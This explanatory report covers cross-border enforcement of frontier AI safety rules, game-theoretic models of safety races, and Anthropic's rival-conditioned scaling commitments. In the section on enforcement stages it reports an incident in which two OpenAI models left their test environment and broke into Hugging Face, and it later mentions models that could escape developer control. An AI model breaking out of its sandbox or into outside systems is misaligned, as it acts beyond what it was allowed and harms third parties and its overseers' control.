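# Enforcing AI rules across borders, and why developers need to know that rivals are held to them

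## What does it take to enforce an AI rule across a border?

Frontier developers are the companies and state bodies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them are in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, but their customers are all over the world. In the past few years, governments have started writing safety rules for these developers. A typical rule requires a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities, publish its plan for handling severe risks, or report serious accidents to an authority.

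AI rules take time and money to follow, so a developer that follows them has an interest in whether its rivals do too. Some of those rivals are under another government, which may have no comparable rule or may not apply the one it has. Cross-border enforcement means trying to hold them to a rule anyway. States have long done this with ships, aircraft and chemicals. Enforcement is harder with AI because it is software, which can reach a foreign customer without passing through a port or customs.

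### The three stages of enforcement

A rule must first bind the developer. Someone must then verify whether the developer kept it. If the developer broke the rule, a consequence must reach the developer, such as a fine it will actually pay or exclusion from a market. Enforcement fails if any of these stages fails. A billion-dollar fine has no effect on a company that nobody can catch, and even perfect surveillance can only document violations if nobody can punish the company.

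In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone outside their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The European Union's duties on providers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but its power to investigate and fine them began only on 2 August 2026. Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The incident may or may not have broken the EU's rules, but the EU had no information of its own about it and could not yet impose a penalty.

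### Making law for people abroad, and making them obey it

International law leaves states fairly free to make laws about conduct abroad, but as a rule they may compel people, by entering an office, seizing a server or collecting a fine, only on their own territory. The classic statement of both principles is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. In practice that usually means the other state must consent. For example, the French parliament may forbid something in Jakarta, but French police may not make arrests there without Indonesia's consent.

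The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of provision, and one reaches further than the other. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the clause on scope, which is very broad. The clause covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are based, and foreign providers of AI systems whose output is used in the Union.

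The powers to compel companies are narrower. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets officials of the AI Office inspect the companies behind certain AI systems. The office is the European Commission's AI supervisor. Its officials may enter premises, copy records and question staff, and if a company resists, national authorities must help them, with police if necessary. But the premises must be "located in the Union", so the law does not let officials enter the offices of a developer based entirely elsewhere.

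To narrow the gap, Article 54 of the Act also requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the article. The representative gives the AI Office a contact in the Union, but the requirement helps less with an unwilling developer, who can ignore it as easily as the safety rule.

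Regulators have the same problem with evidence as with premises. In *When AI Rules Diverge* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), law student Aryan Sharma notes that regulators' power to investigate shrinks once personal data leaves their territory. The same presumably applies to training logs and test results, and a frontier developer's logs have usually never been in the regulator's territory.

### Companies A and B

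Two hypothetical companies illustrate the problem. Company A has its offices, staff and computers in a country with strict rules. Before releasing a model, it must test the model for dangerous abilities and fix any problems it finds. Inspectors are allowed to visit, and if A cheats, a court can take the fine from its bank account. Company B trains comparable models in a country with no such rules, and has no office, employees or bank account in A's country.

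Suppose A's country now passes a law requiring any developer that serves customers there, including B, to run the tests, wherever it is based. If B ignores the law, it has two easy ways to keep serving A's customers.

B can sell to customers in A's country over the internet. It runs its model on servers at home and offers access through a website, where a customer can open an account, pay by card and start sending requests. A's government can order the network operators, banks and app stores on its own territory to stop dealing with B. But customers can get round a block with software that disguises their location, or by buying through a reseller in another country. How well a block works seems to depend on how much of B's income comes from A's country and how closely the government is willing to police its own citizens' connections.

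B can also release an open-weight model, which means putting the trained parameters online as a file that anyone can download and run. A firm in A's country can then run the model on its own machines without dealing with B again. Blocking B's website or ordering B to withdraw the model achieves little at that point, because the downloaded copies remain. The government can still act against domestic firms that host or use the file, but there may be thousands of them.

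Some AI laws cover the release of open weights. California's SB 53 defines "deploying" a model to include making it available to others for copying or modification. The AI Act counts free distribution as supply if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, although it exempts many open-source AI systems from its duties. B's release may therefore be illegal in A's country, but B still has no assets there to seize.

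B might also withdraw from A's country entirely and not try to return. That protects consumers there from B's product and A from B's competition at home, but it does not stop B from training its next model. Exclusion is a decent remedy for a faulty product. But a model that can mount cyberattacks or escape its developer's control could do harm in A's country even if it is never sold there. The AI Act mostly does not address this problem, because research, testing and development before a model reaches the market fall outside its scope.

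A pays for the tests and competes with a rival that does not, which is how a race to the bottom can begin. A could also put itself in B's position by moving to a country with laxer rules. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), compares developers who do this with merchants who docked further along the coast to escape a king's tax. He names no AI developer that has moved for this reason, so for now the incentive is plausible, but there is no observed pattern of developers acting on it.

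### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act is the broadest of the existing rules. The amendment of July 2026 postponed its duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for biometric identification, to 2 December 2027 for free-standing systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts or toys. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine for breaching those duties as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* gives a maximum of 7% or €35 million for practices that the Act bans outright.

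California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The definition doesn't mention where the developer is based. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only these large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2% of revenue. The EU's 3% penalty would be about $15 million for the same company, and would rise with its revenue.

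New York's RAISE Act is law but not yet in effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must register by 1 January 2027, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

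Congress has passed no general safety statute for frontier developers. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would override state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast November's midterm elections, but they consider a federal standard a real possibility. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a federal statute could remove rules as well as add them.

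South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to disclose their use of AI, label AI-generated content, and provide risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" systems. Sharma criticizes it for leaving much of the detail to later regulations and guidelines. The act reaches foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market or Korean users, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to deter a frontier developer.

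China regulates AI by type of service and has no single AI statute. Its 2023 measures on generative AI bind anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, and labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Regulators can order a provider to correct or suspend a service, and can have a foreign service blocked. Sharma warns that enforcement may be selective because so much depends on how officials interpret the rules.

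The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention binds the states that ratify it but places no direct duty on developers. It sets no fines, and states report to a conference of the parties that has no inspectors. Marwala describes the frameworks of the United Nations, the G20 and the G77 as guidance without legal force. No known treaty gives international inspectors the right to enter an AI developer's premises.

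### How comparable the rules are

A developer in A's position will probably ask for B to be held to "the same standard". This assumes the two countries' rules are similar enough to compare, but the most detailed comparison available suggests they often are not.

Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*, examined eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions. According to their companion article for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, they started with the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Those principles had been endorsed by 47 governments. Fritz and Giardini went through the rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 requirements that put the principles into practice (their other write-up counts 74). Only three requirements appeared in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination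 and the disclosure of technical documentation. More than a third appeared in only one or two.

They found divergence at three levels, which China and the EU illustrate. First, the two give the principles different weight. Over 30% of China's requirements concern fairness, compared with 15% of the EU's, while over 40% of the EU's concern accountability. Second, the two pursue the same principle by different means. Both use non-discrimination and data protection rules to secure fairness, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight. Third, requirements that match on paper differ in content. China's non-discrimination rules forbid ethnically discriminatory output and price discrimination by recommendation algorithms, while the EU's rules ban social scoring and require providers of high-risk systems to guard against biased training data.

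The study dates from 2024, when the Brazilian and South Korean texts it draws on were still only bills. It covers AI regulation in general, so a rule on recommendation algorithms counts as much as one on catastrophic risk, and its count of requirements does not show how strict they are. Its broad finding does seem to have held up. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, also finds that the jurisdictions it covers share the same main policy objectives but prioritize them differently.

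Laws aimed only at frontier developers can be much more alike. New York copied most of California's approach, and the remaining differences are mostly of degree. New York requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours and California normally within 15 days, so a developer that meets the shorter deadline meets both. Nobody can rank China's content moderation against the EU's human oversight in that way. If A's country required one and B's country the other, A could complain that B's rules were different but would struggle to show that they were laxer.

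## Why does a conscientious developer need to know that rivals will comply?

Suppose the countries of companies A and B adopt comparable rules. A still has to decide whether to follow them, which would take money and time that B may not spend. Some companies would break the rules whatever their rivals did, and a few might follow them regardless. A conscientious developer would follow a safety rule if it could rely on its rivals to follow it too. It needs assurance, which means well-founded confidence that rivals are complying or will be penalized if they are not.

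Assurance does not always matter, though. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps to identify when it does.

### Two games between A and B

Each company can be careful, testing its model and fixing what the tests find, or careless, skipping the tests and releasing sooner. The payoffs below are made-up points that stand for profit, reputation and anything else the company cares about. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

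| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A is careless** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B is careful, A gets 5 by being careless and 4 by being careful. If B is careless, A gets 2 by being careless and 0 by being careful. A does better by being careless in both cases, and so does B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Trusting B doesn't solve the problem, because even if A were certain that B would run the tests, A would gain a point by skipping its own.

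The game changes if a careless company facing a careful one gets 3 instead of 5, perhaps because its best engineers would resign or its managers would be unhappy to win that way. A now does better being careful if B is careful (4 against 3), but still does better being careless if B is careless (2 against 0). This is an assurance game. It has two equilibria (outcomes where neither company can gain by changing its own choice alone), one with both companies careful and one with both careless.

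A's choice now depends on what it expects of B. If A expects B to be careful with probability p, A's average payoff is 4p if it is careful and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it is careless. Being careful is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p must be above 2/3. A company that is only 60% sure its rival will be careful will skip the tests, even though it would much rather that both companies ran them.

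A conscientious developer, A, has payoffs like those in the assurance game, so it prefers to be careful if its rival, B, is careful too. But A's conscience is not enough to keep it careful if B's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, because B will then be careless whatever A does, and A's best reply is to be careless too. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives a two-player example of this kind, in which mutual carelessness is the only equilibrium even though one player would prefer to match a careful rival. So A has to know about B's incentives as well as its intentions, because even a sincere-sounding promise gives little assurance if B would gain by breaking it.

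### Five things that make it easier to be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, write A's decision in general form. Let a be A's payoff if both companies are careful, b if only A is careful, c if only A is careless, and d if both are careless. It is rational for A to be careful if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Five factors follow from this inequality:

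- high trust (a larger p)
- shared upside (a larger a)
- low exposure, so that being careful alone is not too costly (a larger b)
- low advantage from being the only careless one (a smaller c)
- shared downside (a smaller d)

In the assurance game, raising a or b by one point, or lowering c or d by one point, reduces the confidence A needs from 2/3 to 1/2. Legal liability for accidents, for example, lowers c and d, and customers who pay extra for safe products raise a and b. Close competition raises c, and with it the confidence A needs, because a small saving on safety may decide which of two evenly matched companies is ahead.

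Askell and colleagues also point out that if one company shows that it trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and that distrust can escalate in the same way. They therefore stress the importance of companies being open about what they are doing.

### Adding a penalty

Enforcement penalizes carelessness. A company deciding in advance whether to be careless weighs the expected penalty, E, which is the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. An E of 1.5 could be a 50% chance of losing 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 15.

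If we subtract E from every payoff for being careless in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A still gets 4 for being careful if B is careful and 0 if B is careless.

| Expected penalty | A careless, B careful | A careless, B careless | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Careless, whatever B does |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Careless, whatever B does |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Careful if p is above 1/2 |
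| 3 | 2 | −1 | Careful, whatever B does |

An expected penalty E below 1 changes nobody's behaviour. If E is between 1 and 2, the dilemma becomes an assurance game, and A should be careful if it puts the probability that B will be careful above 2 − E. That threshold is 1/2 at E = 1.5 and 1/10 at E = 1.9. If E is above 2, A should be careful even if it is sure that B won't be.

A mid-range penalty, such as 1.5, allows two companies to run the tests if each is moderately sure that the other will, though it doesn't force either of them to. A regulator with limited powers could therefore do some good if the companies can also check on each other.

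### When the penalty reaches only A

So far E has been the same for both companies, but it probably differs when they are in different countries. If A's country has no way to punish B, B's expected penalty is close to zero, however large the fine in the statute.

If E is 3 for A and 0 for B, A complies, because being careful gets it 4 rather than 2 if B is careful, and 0 rather than −1 if B is careless. B faces no penalty, so it remains careless. A therefore gets 0 and B gets 5. A would have got 2 with no enforcement, and 4 if both companies had faced the same penalty.

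A company can sincerely want a strict rule and still oppose a law that binds only itself, because it ranks equal enforcement first, no enforcement second and one-sided enforcement last. B also prefers equal enforcement (4) to none (2), but it does best when only A is bound (5). B therefore has a reason to praise strict rules in A's country while avoiding them itself.

A weaker one-sided penalty gives an even worse result. If E is 1.5 for A alone, A knows that B will be careless, and it gets 0 by running the tests or 0.5 by being careless and risking the fine, so it risks the fine. A's government occasionally collects a fine, but neither developer runs the tests.

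However, these payoffs are the companies', not the public's. The public may well be safer with one careful developer than with none, so a government can have good reason to bind A even if it can't bind B and A loses as a result.

The timing of the penalty also matters. If B is careless and a court later fines it 3 points, the fine goes to a treasury and A still has 0. Unless the penalty also wins back A's lost customers, for example by excluding B from the market, A benefits only if the prospect of punishment makes B careful from the start. A therefore needs to be confident that B will comply before committing itself, and a record of eventually catching cheats helps A only as evidence about the next round.

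### How a race to the bottom works

Real companies repeatedly adjust their safety spending in response to their rivals, rather than choosing once between careful and careless. A race to the bottom is competition in which firms or governments lower their standards because others do or may. Askell and colleagues describe how this could happen among AI companies. If one company spends less on safety in order to develop faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, which gives the rivals a reason to cut their own spending. If they all do, they finish in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth it. Governments can do the same with regulation. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see this danger in the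 rivalry between the United States and China.

Competition that hurts all the competitors can still be good for customers, as in a price war. Competing by cutting safety is different because much of the harm falls on people who are neither the company nor its customers. But a race to the bottom on safety isn't inevitable, even when speed is valuable. Drug companies also want to be first but don't race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the lowest level of safety to an acceptable one.

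*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models this idea. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions when µ is small.

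Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous without gaining anything. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). If that value is above 1, the team chooses total safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

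Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. For µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. If e falls to 0.5 in the two-team race, the 33% drops to 19% and the 42% to 23%. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, more competitors can make it safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats a large field.

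The percentages depend entirely on the chosen values of µ and e, which nobody has measured for real developers. The model also ends with a single winner, whereas the AI industry has so far had several leading companies at once. The directions of the effects are still informative, though one of them complicates the case for assurance.

### Knowing what rivals can do and knowing what they are doing

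Information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, the risk rises from 0% to 42% as they learn more. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it learns that a rival is right behind, it cuts precautions to stay in front.

Assurance differs from this information because it concerns how careful rivals are rather than how capable they are. An inspector who tells A that B has run its safety tests makes it easier for A to run its own. If the inspector also reveals that B's new model is nearly as good as A's, A may start to rush. A system for checking compliance would probably reveal some of both, so its designers would have to consider what inspectors pass on.

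The result also depends on the assumption that the top score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption in a model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. The state that is ahead is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on a number they call decisiveness. With a lead of half a point, the leader wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and more than 99% of the time if it is 10. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that learn they are close cut more corners, but states that learn they are far apart cut fewer.

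Overestimating a rival can be as dangerous as having a close one. The atomic bomb is a historical example. The United States did not know how far Germany's bomb program had progressed, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

A gap between rivals can reduce risk in other models too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In its model, a lagging state holds off using the risky technology until it catches up with the leader, as long as the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable. A wider gap raises the risk between bitter enemies, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, who summarise the work.

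### The same problem between states

The kind of governance that can work also depends on which game the players are in. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that if the problem is mainly coordination, shared norms may be enough, and professional bodies can set standards that most people follow because others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, norms alone may not last, and strong states or international bodies may need to apply explicit rewards and sanctions. Emery-Xu et al. expect competition between states over AI to be mostly a prisoner's dilemma, because economic advances in AI quickly become military ones.

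They are fairly relaxed about countries having different rules for how people use AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and America doesn't, the harm falls mostly on Americans. They worry more about differing rules on developing dangerous technology, because a state may gain by cutting corners and the danger crosses borders. They write that a country restricting only itself is "not unlike hoping unilateral disarmament will lead to world peace". Such a country has the same problem as company A when E = 3.

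Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a company or state that doesn't know whether it will win the race has reason to want rules that limit the race. As it grows more confident of winning, it may want fewer rules, or rules that mainly keep others out. A leading developer's call for everyone to meet the same standard could therefore be a conscientious developer's request for assurance or an incumbent's attempt to burden smaller rivals, and the two can sound identical. Developers can also use the argument about rivals to weaken a rule instead of extending it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the French developer Mistral, lobbying for looser rules on general-purpose models, told European regulators that strict rules could hold back European firms trying to catch up.

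### Is AI development really a prisoner's dilemma?

Dasdan argues that the common view that AI companies have no choice but to race depends on two conditions: each developer gains by accelerating whatever the others do, and every developer would be better off if all of them held back. If both hold, universal acceleration is the only equilibrium, and it is worse for everyone than universal restraint. Computer-checked proofs back this theorem, but Dasdan acknowledges using informal argument to claim that AI development meets the two conditions.

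The argument that a developer does better by accelerating, whatever its rivals do, is that it gains a decisive lead if they hold back and avoids becoming irrelevant if they accelerate. But if no developer gains by being the only one to accelerate, universal restraint is also an equilibrium, and developers need assurance that their rivals will hold back too. Dasdan cites a formal model by Abraham and colleagues in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma under only some assumptions and a coordination game under the others. Katzke and Futerman, whom Dasdan also cites, reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to superintelligence and call it a "trust dilemma", which is another name for an assurance game.

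The second condition can also fail, because a developer that expects to win may prefer the race to a world in which everyone holds back. Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would harm the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that a lead may not last. This reply holds only if the catastrophic risks are large enough to outweigh the prize and developers take them into account. Dasdan calls the assumption that developers will do so the more tenuous of the two.

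The two conditions are in some tension. The more a developer believes its own carelessness could end in disaster, the more it should want everyone to hold back, which supports the second condition. But it should also see less to gain from being the only careless one, which undermines the first. A developer that fears its own technology is therefore more likely to be in an assurance game, where evidence about its rivals can change what it does. One that dismisses the danger is more likely to be in a dilemma, where it will change its behavior only if a penalty or something else changes its payoffs.

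Companies in a prisoner's dilemma can also sustain cooperation if they play it repeatedly. A and B compete with every new model, so each could threaten to be careless forever after if it catches the other cheating. Dasdan proves when this threat is enough. With the payoffs in the first table, cheating once gains 1 point, while lasting cooperation is worth 2 points more per round than mutual carelessness. If cheats are certain to be caught, the threat works as long as each company values a point in the next round at least a third as much as a point today. That minimum rises to 83% if the chance of catching a cheat is only 10%, and to 98% if the chance is 1%.

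So in principle two patient companies that can see what the other is doing don't need a regulator, but in practice the arrangement has drawbacks. The only punishment is for everyone to become careless, which puts the public at risk. The calculation also assumes that nobody ever raises a false alarm. And if one very powerful model could settle the race, a company has little reason to care about later rounds. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that treating AI development as a one-off game generally makes the prospects look too bleak, but that very rapid progress would bring it closer to one.

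They also doubt the starting assumption that it pays to be first. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that entering later is often better. If that is true of AI, A loses less by taking its time and needs less assurance about B.

### When regulating the race does harm

All of this assumes that the careful option is better for everybody. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) treats that as an open question. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which competitors tend to copy whatever behaviour is doing well, to work out separately when safe behaviour is best for the group and when it spreads without help. A rule is useful where safe behaviour is best for the group but doesn't spread by itself. If it would spread anyway, the rule adds only paperwork. If the group would gain more from speed than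 it would lose through accidents, a rule that makes everyone careful leaves the group worse off.

The answer depends partly on how long the race lasts. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which models races among competitors with unequal influence, treats the behaviour that is best for the group as different in short and long races. The case for equal enforcement therefore depends on whether the rule is worth enforcing. If a rule is burdensome and prevents little harm, enforcing it on B as well as A is fairer to A but doesn't improve the rule.

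This objection is weaker for rules against catastrophic accidents than for rules in general, because it would take a great deal of extra speed to make up for a catastrophe. It applies more strongly to rules such as a reporting requirement that produces documents nobody reads.

### Could safety be a selling point?

Perhaps A doesn't need B to comply, because customers will reward A for being careful. Anthropic's hope for a "race to the top" rests partly on this idea. Askell and colleagues accept that customers who know how safe a product is, and care about it, will pay more for a safe one or refuse to buy a dangerous one. A company that releases an unsafe product also risks its reputation, lawsuits and stricter regulation.

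They give several reasons why this may fall short for AI. Most customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, just as airline passengers can't inspect aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to learn which are safe when a failure could be catastrophic. Developers may also be overconfident. Most importantly, many of the victims of an accident would not be customers, and a company has no commercial reason to care about harm that it never pays for. The paper dates from 2019, when there was very little regulation specific to AI, but its point about outsiders still holds. A bank that buys a model will want it to keep the bank's data safe, but it has much less reason to pay extra to prevent the same model from helping a stranger attack a power station.

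Even where safety sells, A may have a reason to be careless if B is careful. If safety-minded customers raise the payoff of a company that is careful alone from 0 to 3 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A does better by being careful when B is careless (3 against 2), but by being careless when B is careful (5 against 4), because B is already serving the customers who care about safety. Each company wants to do the opposite of the other. In a game like this, as Askell and colleagues note, trusting a rival more gives a company less reason to cooperate. Assurance that the rival will be careful would then do harm, but a penalty for carelessness would still help.

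So the selling point works best for failures that customers notice and worst for rare disasters that mainly hurt other people. The safety rules for frontier developers are largely about those disasters.

### How worried are experts?

There is little direct evidence on how much competition makes AI companies cut corners, but experts have given their judgements. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. The experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race to develop and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

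If companies and governments carried on as before, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6%, with a margin of error from about 12% to 22%. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. The chance was higher for dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and the centralisation of power (18.0%).

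In the scenario where companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the figure for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, one of the largest falls for any risk. The figure for the centralisation of power, which started only slightly higher, fell to 11%. The experts seem to have thought racing was relatively treatable.

These numbers are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies. Experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, which they may take more seriously than others do. When all participants chose the three risks that most concerned them, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. The description of the mitigations was also deliberately brief, so some experts may have been thinking of binding international rules and others only of better practice by companies.

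## Have AI developers made their safety commitments depend on rivals?

Some have, and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has described its conditions in the most detail. In February 2026 it rewrote its main safety policy so that it must take the most burdensome precautions only if its competitors also take them or if it has a clear lead over them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted shorter clauses about rivals.

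### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous capabilities that a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that each would require. Anthropic committed to pause if its models were about to acquire one of these capabilities before the safeguards were ready. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

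Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, was much looser. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

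Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The unconditional commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The recommendations include securing models against theft by well-resourced states. Anthropic writes of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

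Anthropic changed its default for future safeguards, as Williams and Freund point out. It did not weaken any safeguard already in place. The default used to be strict safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if a rival was careless. Now the default is weaker safeguards, which it must strengthen only if its rivals are careful or it is well ahead. The change matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, because Anthropic is then no longer bound to the stricter safeguards.

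### The commitments in Appendix A

The conditions are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which covers three scenarios. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, that term meant, in practice, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

The scenario "Anthropic in the lead" applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to one. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, which does not require clear evidence.

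The scenario closest to the assurance game is "Competitors have strong safety measures." It applies when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it can.

The word "all" makes this condition hard to meet. If Anthropic had five such competitors and was 90% sure of each, it would be only 59% sure of all five, assuming their behaviour was unrelated. A single company could keep the commitment from applying by being secretive, even if it was being careful. The appendix makes no exception for competitors abroad.

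"General upleveling" applies when a competitor adopts a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a "significant effort" to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything. This commitment requires the least of Anthropic. It is also the easiest to trigger, because it takes only one such competitor and doesn't require a highly capable model.

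If Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them is careless, neither of the commitments to delay applies. Company A is in this position when it faces company B. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover. The addition does not oblige Anthropic to pause, and Anthropic's changelog describes it as mostly a clarification.

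Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, changed the definition of "highly capable" but left the rest of the appendix as it was. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The definition is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. It is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it decides for itself when the threshold has been met.

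Anthropic apparently reached that point in the autumn. It announced that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). If this is the threshold used in the appendix, both commitments to delay now depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has written that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody else is close. The remaining scenario for delay is the one in which every competitor is demonstrably careful.

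### Anthropic's reasons, and how far they go

Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

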